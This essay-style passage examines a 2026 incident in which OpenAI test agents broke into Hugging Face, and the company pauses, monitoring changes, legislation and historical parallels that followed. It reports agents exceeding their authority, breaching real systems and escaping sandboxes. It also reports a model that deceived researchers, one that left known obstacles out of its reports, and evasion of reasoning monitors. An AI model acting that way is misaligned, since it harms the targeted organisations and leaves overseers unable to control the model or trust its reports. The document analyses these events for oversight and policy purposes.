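| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI went public fairly quickly, ten days after the break-in, but its staff had seen the agents misbehaving more than seven weeks before it stopped the tests. Hugging Face also knew about the attack before OpenAI did. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they had already been revoked.

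One team had noticed the problem in May, but the leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know what that team had seen. They treated the problem as a set of holes in the software and closed the ones they had found. OpenAI later discovered that training had rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in unintended ways, which may be why the agents found new holes so quickly.

The tests were also partly to blame. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI says it is now training its models to stop and report when a task is broken. Removing these tasks instead would probably have led to fewer problems in the next test, but it would have left the models just as unwilling to give up.

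Outsiders could check only part of this account. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Most public information about the warnings OpenAI missed in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also broken into real systems during tests, Axios reported. Anthropic's cases went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In June, an OpenAI agent researching health spending had gained access to an Australian government website. Australian authorities criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to tell them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October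 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*, which summarises a Live Science report.

By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI found these cases in a review begun after the Hugging Face incident, which was impossible to hide. Without that incident, the other cases might have gone undiscovered.

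### What OpenAI stopped and what it resumed

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code. For two weeks, it also stopped using *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for success, on the models it planned to release. Its largest planned runs stayed paused longer, while smaller ones continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

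Later that month, another research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. Some succeeded, though OpenAI said it found no easy way for them to reach the internet without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced this three weeks later.

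OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted outside its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

This is good evidence for the optimists. A company in a close race stopped some of its most important work and gave up a release, even though the harm so far had been limited. OpenAI, which calls the incident a "warning shot", apologised and also changed its rules. For the most severe alarms, for example, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that rule had applied to the alarm of 27 June, the test would probably have stopped two weeks before the break-in.

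But the two pauses in training were short, adding up to 25 days, and much other work continued during them. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, 25 days is about a fifth of the doubling time.

It is also unclear how much OpenAI corrected the models themselves. It said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what work it had done. Less than two months later, on 17 November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". The passages quoted by thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, say that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported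 on its work. (It could still be better than the version that OpenAI cancelled, since the comparison is with an older model.)

After July, OpenAI required monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever it trained or tested them with tools. This monitoring is one of the main repairs, and it may already be getting weaker, because GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. Monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

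METR and Redwood Research also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected the safeguards on its products, but the two groups had not verified this when they published their findings in October, The Straits Times reported.

### How far law lags behind

Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful AI systems. In late November the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

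Legislators responded to the break-in within days, but their bill wouldn't have covered it. The bill applies only to incidents outside structured testing and to systems that companies offer to others, whereas the break-in began during a test and mainly involved an unreleased model.

Other bills have also moved slowly. Eleven had passed committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Federal reviews of new models remain voluntary. A bill introduced in November would make them compulsory, but would let developers release a model if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

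Officials who already had the powers they needed were quicker. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about five weeks after the company's announcement.

A law can take a long time to have any effect after it passes. Illinois enacted a law on AI audits in July 2026, but the audits don't start until 2028, about 18 months later. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it will double four to five times in that period. If models could do a day's work when the law was enacted, their successors could do 16 to 32 days' work by the time the audits start.

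The European Union, by contrast, has postponed its main rules for high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it would grow 16-fold during the first delay alone. But these rules cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the unfairness of a hiring tool doesn't grow in proportion to the length of tasks AI can do.

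Counting doublings can also overstate how outdated a law will be. A rule that requires developers to pass a particular test may be useless after 18 months, but one that lets auditors examine developers' current work may still work. Once an agency has the power to stop a dangerous system, it could respond to the next incident within days.

Even with the power to block a model, the government would still have to be able to use it early enough. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would let the government block a model only if it could foresee the model soon causing over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), none of the recently disclosed incidents did that much harm. A small break-in could still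 be evidence of a much larger risk, but the government would have to prove this in court. The bill would also require companies to report major incidents, which should help people notice problems sooner.

### Could a backlash force a correction?

Jedlička thinks people will resist long before AI has taken over their institutions. He uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before that AI exists. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. A widespread belief that AI is about to escape human control could instead lead people to prevent the escape.

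He gives several reasons to doubt that the world will slide smoothly into disempowerment. Some of the workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals who may find it easier to organise than earlier workers did. Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Countries also have very different institutions. Europe's stronger protection for workers could soften the shock of lost jobs, while China's government keeps tighter control over AI and public debate. Disempowerment would be global only if the same decline happened in all these places.

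The American elections of November 2026, held while mass unemployment was still only a fear, give him some support. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Democrats won both houses, and their incoming committee chairs promised to investigate AI companies. They also took full control of six more states, which may act faster than Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

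The poll asked about AI and data centres together, so it is harder to tell what the voters were objecting to. A data centre can push up electricity bills for people who live nearby, and someone who votes against one may have no opinion about who will control the economy in 2040. Whatever the voters' reasons, restrictions on data centres could slow AI down, or they could just move the buildings somewhere else.

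Jedlička argues convincingly against a smooth slide, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument can survive a rough one if the people who resist lose. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", including people who work for AI companies or their suppliers and have good reasons to defend them. If that bloc grows faster than the opposition, resistance gets harder the longer people wait.

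### When societies have restrained a technology

One reply to the backlash argument is that slow harms with many causes may never provoke much of a backlash. Even a backlash with a clear target can fail. The Luddites attacked textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, but Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime, the army put the movement down, and mechanisation continued.

Farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s had more success. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé thought the machines did not return on the old scale. Farmers had gained little from them while labour was so cheap.

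Later cases make it easier to compare how long a correction takes once somebody has raised the alarm.

| Technology | Early warning | Main response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, a sedative | A German doctor links it to birth defects (1961) | The maker withdraws it in West Germany (1961) | Weeks |
| Gene splicing | Scientists raise concerns about safety (1973) | The United States issues safety guidelines (1976) | 3 years |
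| CFCs | Chemists warn of damage to the ozone layer (1974) | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol (1987) | 13 years |
| Leaded petrol | Workers making the additive die (1924) | The United States starts to phase it out (1970s) | About 50 years |
| Fossil fuels | Scientists warn President Johnson about the climate (1965) | Yearly carbon dioxide emissions have more than tripled since | 60 years so far |

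The delay depends on how easily people can trace the harm and replace the technology, and has little to do with how much harm was done. Thalidomide injured about 10,000 children, and lead harmed far more. But thalidomide caused rare limb deformities, which doctors could trace to a drug the mothers had taken early in pregnancy. Lead made many children slightly less intelligent, which nobody could detect by looking at one child. The harm from CFCs was also invisible, but CFCs were much easier to replace than fossil fuels, which most of the world's economy ran on.

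Two of these cases suggest that people don't always have to wait for a disaster before they act. In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause in some gene-splicing experiments before anyone had been hurt, and the following year they discussed safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. Their field was small and mostly publicly funded, and little money was yet at stake.

The United States also escaped most of the harm from thalidomide, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the drug without better evidence that it was safe. The law already let her keep it off the market without proving that it was dangerous.

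Five cases can't establish a rule, and someone else might have chosen a different five. This history is also subject to survivorship bias, as Jedlička warns, because everyone who studies it belongs to a civilisation that hasn't yet destroyed itself.

Still, the comparison is useful for AI. The Hugging Face break-in was more like thalidomide, because it had an identifiable victim and date, and investigators could trace it to particular models. The gradual loss of human influence would be more like leaded petrol, with a small effect on almost everyone and many other possible explanations for it. If correcting that loss took fifty years, a ten-year takeoff would end well before the correction was complete.

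### Lock-in as a deadline

Corrections also get more expensive as people build around a technology. Jedlička gives the example of Britain's railways, which used tracks of different widths. The wider track had done better in speed trials, but the narrower one already covered far more of the country, and in 1846 Parliament chose it for most new lines. The Great Western Railway didn't convert the last of its wide track until 1892.

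Some simple arithmetic shows how this sets a deadline. Suppose that giving up a technology today would cost *C*, that carrying on will eventually do harm *H*, and that the cost of giving it up doubles every *D* years. Stopping is then worthwhile only for the next

*D* × log₂(*H*/*C*) years

If the harm is ten times the loss from stopping today, and that loss doubles every year, stopping remains worthwhile for 3.3 years. If the harm is a hundred times the loss, stopping remains worthwhile for 6.6 years, only 3.3 years longer. People may also miss the deadline because they don't know how large the harm will be until much of it has happened.

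In 2026, OpenAI acted well before any such deadline. No customers relied on its internal tests or on the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra. It had been in a weaker position with GPT-4o, because users were already attached to it. In a study that Jedlička cites, children formed strong bonds with home robots within days, even though the robots couldn't talk. Dependence of this kind could develop much faster than a railway network.

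Some choices may be hard to reverse even before a product has any users. Jedlička calls these "foundational imprints", early decisions about data and training that leave traces in later models. A developer that discovers a fault in one of these decisions may have to discard several generations of work, and its competitors may not wait.

People can push the deadline back by making the technology easier to give up. In this example, halving the losses from giving it up gains a year. A hospital could prepare by having its doctors diagnose patients without AI one day a month, so that they keep the skill. Governments could require similar drills for banks and power grids. Without such preparation, an official might not dare to shut down a dangerous system, even with the legal power to do so.
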